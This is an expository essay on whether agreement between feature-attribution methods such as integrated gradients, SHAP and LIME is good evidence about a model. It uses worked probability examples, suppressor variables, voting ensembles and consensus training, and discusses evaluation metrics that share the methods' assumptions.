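Suppose there is a 50% chance that a feature contributed to a refusal. Two methods each give the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the feature contributed. A yes from either method alone raises the probability to 80%.

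If the methods err independently, both say yes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 when the claim is true and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 when it is false. After two yeses, the probability is therefore

$$\frac{0.64}{0.64 + 0.04} \approx 0.94$$

If the second method always repeats the first, the probability stays at 80%. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticises an earlier probabilistic model for comparing only full independence and full dependence. The table adds a case in between, in which the second method copies the first method half the time and otherwise errs independently.

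| Second method | Both say yes if true | Both say yes if false | Probability after two yeses | How often the methods agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 100% |
| Copies half the time | 0.72 | 0.12 | 86% | 84% |
| Independent | 0.64 | 0.04 | 94% | 68% |

In the table, the methods that agree most often provide the least evidence when they agree, because all the methods are equally accurate and a high rate of agreement can only come from shared errors. In practice, two methods may also agree often because both are very accurate, and a user cannot tell which is the case from the rate of agreement alone.

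Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, argue that lines of evidence can rest on different materials, assumptions or theories without being probabilistically independent, and that several such lines can even support a hypothesis less than one does. Suppose a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, and our two methods each have a 20% chance of error in either case. If they never err together when the claim is true but always err together when it is false, both will support it with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Support from both methods then makes the claim 75% likely, compared with 80% for support from one method alone.

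Integrated gradients computes gradients and KernelSHAP masks parts of the input, but with a black baseline both assign zero to the black parts of a photograph, whatever the network does. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that the network ignores those parts.

### Errors that many methods share

Nearly all of our methods share some errors. Suppose one microphone records a voice plus traffic noise, $x_1 = z + \eta$, and another records only the noise, $x_2 = \eta$. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the voice $z$ perfectly, although $x_2$, which statisticians call a suppressor variable, contains no information about the voice. Vanilla gradients, integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME with on/off masks all give $x_2$ a nonzero score. For $z = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, vanilla gradients returns (1, −1), and the other three return (1.5, −0.5) with a baseline of zeros.

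In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived this for a more general problem with correlated noise. They found that plain gradients, SHAP, integrated gradients and LIME all credit the suppressor. In some versions of the problem, the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of the informative feature. Their printed formula for integrated gradients squares the feature values, but on a linear model the score should be the weight times the feature's distance from its baseline. With the corrected formula, the suppressor still gets a non-zero score unless it is at its baseline.

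Some people take the scores as evidence that $x_2$ is related to the target, and the scores mislead them. A defender of these methods can reply that the scores are still right about the model, because it does use $x_2$. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a high score for a protected attribute, such as sex, may mean that the model uses the attribute to remove its influence from other features. If several methods give sex a high score, their agreement does not settle whether the model discriminates.

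Other shared errors concern the model itself. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for moderately rich classes of models, methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is linear if its explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of its explanations of each. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

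Two models with one feature each, $f(x) = x$ and $f(x) = 3x - 2x^2$, show how this can happen. Both output 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so integrated gradients and the Shapley value return 1 for each. But a slight increase in $x$ from 1 raises the output of the first model and lowers that of the second. The two methods agree, yet neither attribution shows which way the output would move. Running each model at $x = 1.01$ would show it. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend stating the task concretely, since simple repeated evaluations of the model can then outperform more complex attribution methods.

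Agreement can also come from the data. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a study of explanations for models that detect poultry disease from sound, warns that steady background noise can look robust because it receives high scores across many models and methods. It also criticises consensus measures that do not test whether agreement exceeds chance.

### What agreement within a family can establish

A more modest argument from agreement works for related methods. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* summarises a version of it for scientific models that share core assumptions but make different simplifications. If a result still holds when the simplifications change, some of them were not responsible for it. This increases confidence that the result follows from the core assumptions, but not that those assumptions are true.

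Suppose LIME and KernelSHAP divide a photo of a dog into the same segments, cover segments with the same grey, and both rank the dog's head first. The ranking probably does not depend on how each method weights the masked images, but it may still depend on the use of grey. If TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP agree when they remove features in the same way, KernelSHAP has probably drawn enough samples for an accurate estimate.

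Even this argument needs the simplifications to be independent of each other. *The epistemic value of independent lies* (2021) objects that the probabilistic independence such arguments require is not achievable for scientific models. Schupbach suggests defining diversity of evidence in terms of explanation instead. A further method is then useful if it can rule out a rival explanation of the agreement so far. For LIME and KernelSHAP, the obvious rival is that both methods use grey as the replacement, so rerunning both with a blurred replacement is more useful than adding a third method that also uses grey.

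### Disagreement without error

One might also argue that if two methods disagree, at least one must be wrong. This is false when the methods measure different things, as in the linear example where (2, 0.5) and (2, 5) were both correct. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a protocol for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as pixels or words.
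2. Compare the baselines and the rules for representing absent features.
3. Compare each method with a more expensive run of itself to estimate its approximation error.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods still differ once all of this matches.

Attributions can differ because they explain different outputs of the same model, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a classifier gives class A a raw score of $x$ and class B a raw score of $2x$, then converts these scores into probabilities with softmax. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, A's raw score rises by 1 but its probability falls from 0.50 to 0.27. The same method correctly gives $x$ a contribution of 1 when applied to A's raw score and −0.23 when applied to A's probability.

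The protocol is more permissive than Sarpong and Commey's own principle about informative disagreement, which also requires the methods to share a path. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can pass every check in the protocol on $x_1^2x_2$ and still differ. Under the principle, this gap reflects the difference in path. But with a shared baseline, the two methods would agree if the model had no interactions, so the gap also shows that the features interact. A disagreement between methods that differ in one known choice can therefore be informative about the model.

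*GRANITE* (2026) uses this by tracing disagreements to interactions and dependence between features, then separately explaining regions of the data where these cause less disagreement. Suppose a model returns $x_1$ for homeowners and $-x_1$ for tenants. Across all customers, methods can divide the interaction between $x_1$ and home ownership differently. Among homeowners alone, the model is $x_1$, so methods that measure contributions from the same baseline agree. Vanilla gradients would still differ from them, because gradients measure how sensitive the output is to $x_1$, not how much $x_1$ contributes to it.

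### Voting

Instead of choosing between explanations, a user can combine them. Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, let ten methods vote on the most important patches of an image. One of their voting rules, the Borda count, gives a patch more points the higher a method ranks it. The theory behind such rules assumes that the rankings are independent and that a ranking $\pi$ becomes exponentially less likely the further it is from the true ranking $\pi^*$:

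$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto \exp\bigl(-\gamma\, d(\pi, \pi^*)\bigr)$$

where $\gamma$ sets how quickly the probability falls. The researchers compared voting by all ten methods with voting by a selected few whose rankings fitted this noise model. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-18, they masked the winning patches and measured the network's performance, so lower scores were better. The best single method scored 0.34, the Borda count over all methods 0.35, and the Borda count over the selected methods 0.31. On a related score based on changed predictions, the best single method stayed ahead, with 0.34 against 0.37 for the selective vote. On skin images, the selective vote won on both scores.

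This is reasonable evidence that voting by every available method is a poor default, but weaker evidence that the noise model explains the improvement. The true ranking is unknown, so Xu and colleagues measured distances from the result of the vote. Methods that share an error can pass this test because their rankings lie close to the wrong result they produce together. The selection also took the top-ranked explanations first, so it may have helped simply by excluding bad ones. Voting by the same number of randomly chosen methods would be a useful control.

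Xu and colleagues address the worry about independence in another experiment, where they trained separate networks on separate parts of the data and found no meaningful difference in the votes. This made the networks more independent but not the methods, which still used the same baselines and formulas on every network.

If we choose the most important feature by majority vote across methods, the result can also depend on how many related methods we include. On the earlier linear model, vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad rank $x_1$ first, while integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP rank $x_2$ first, so $x_2$ wins by three votes to two. If we add deconvolution and guided backpropagation, which both reduce to the plain gradient on linear models, $x_1$ wins by four to three even though the model is the same.

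*WISCA* (2025) weights explanations instead of counting votes. It rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and, for regression, multiplies them by $e^{-\alpha|y-\hat y|}$, where $y$ is the true value, $\hat y$ the prediction and $\alpha$ a setting, so explanations of poor predictions count less. This makes sense for finding features that matter to the task, but an explanation of a wrong prediction can still be accurate. The weighting also doesn't correct errors that the methods share.

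### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, changed the model instead of the explanations. They trained networks on three tables of data to predict well and, at the same time, to make vanilla gradients and integrated gradients correlate. In effect, training minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\bigl(\mu s + (1-\mu)p\bigr)$$

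where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the prediction error, $s$ and $p$ are the Spearman and Pearson correlations between the two explanations, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, which would reward disagreement.)

On California house prices, the share of feature pairs that the two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. It also rose from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training did not use. The networks became less accurate, though they still outperformed linear models.

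These percentages compare explanations of two different models. Training a new model cannot show which explanation of the old one was right, so it doesn't help an applicant the old model has already rejected. The training also rewards agreement directly, so agreement afterwards is weaker evidence that the explanations are correct.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the explanations agreed only because they had become uninformative. They added random features to the data and checked how often one of them appeared among the five highest-scoring features. For LIME on electricity data, the rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1% with the new training, whereas random rankings would include such a feature over 98% of the time. For SmoothGrad on bank marketing data, it fell from 43.1% to under 1%. So the explanations did not become meaningless, but because the test covers only features with no predictive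 value, it does not show whether the useful features are in the right order.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also checked whether the training improved agreement only by making the networks more linear. It did make them more linear, but penalising large weights did so to a similar degree and hardly improved agreement. The researchers concede that consensus does not inherently make a model more interpretable. They see its benefit as practical, because the choice of method matters less when the methods agree.

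### Metrics that favour related methods

If agreement is weak evidence, scoring each explanation with a quality metric may not solve the problem, because many metrics remove features and measure the change in output, as perturbation-based methods do, and so can share a method's assumptions. The test by Covert and colleagues on 100 handwritten digits shows how much this matters. The table compares Shapley values computed with two removal strategies, zeros and a surrogate model. A higher loss is better in the deletion version described earlier, which removes the most important pixels first, and worse in the insertion version, which removes the least important first.

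| How the test removes pixels | Deletion, zeros | Deletion, surrogate | Insertion, zeros | Insertion, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets them to zero | 10.286 | 4.443 | 0.134 | 0.347 |
| Uses the surrogate | 0.466 | 3.151 | 0.100 | 0.014 |
| Uses a new model trained with missing pixels | 0.690 | 3.728 | 0.054 | 0.015 |

Each kind of explanation scores best when the test removes pixels the same way the explanation method does. Covert and colleagues included the new model as a fairer test because no explanation method uses it, and explanations based on the surrogate score best under it. However, the new model and the surrogate are also related, since both approximate the conditional distribution. Covert and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that testing with the new model measures how much information the pixels contain rather than how faithfully an explanation describes the original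 model.

The voting experiment has the same weakness. Xu and colleagues scored their explanations by masking patches of the image, and two of the ten voting methods, occlusion and feature ablation, also remove parts of the image. A metric can even confirm an error that the methods share. Wilming and colleagues showed that pixel flipping, a widely used test that measures how much performance drops when features are removed, also assigns importance to the suppressor variable.

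A test with a known answer avoids much of this circularity. Sarpong and Commey describe one for text classifiers, in which researchers add to the training data a word that gives away the class, verify that the trained model relies on it, and check whether each method ranks it near the top. To test the argument from agreement, researchers could use the same design to compare how often a top-ranked word is the planted one when two methods both choose it and when only one does. Repeating this for related and unrelated pairs of methods would measure how much stronger agreement is as evidence when the methods have less in common.
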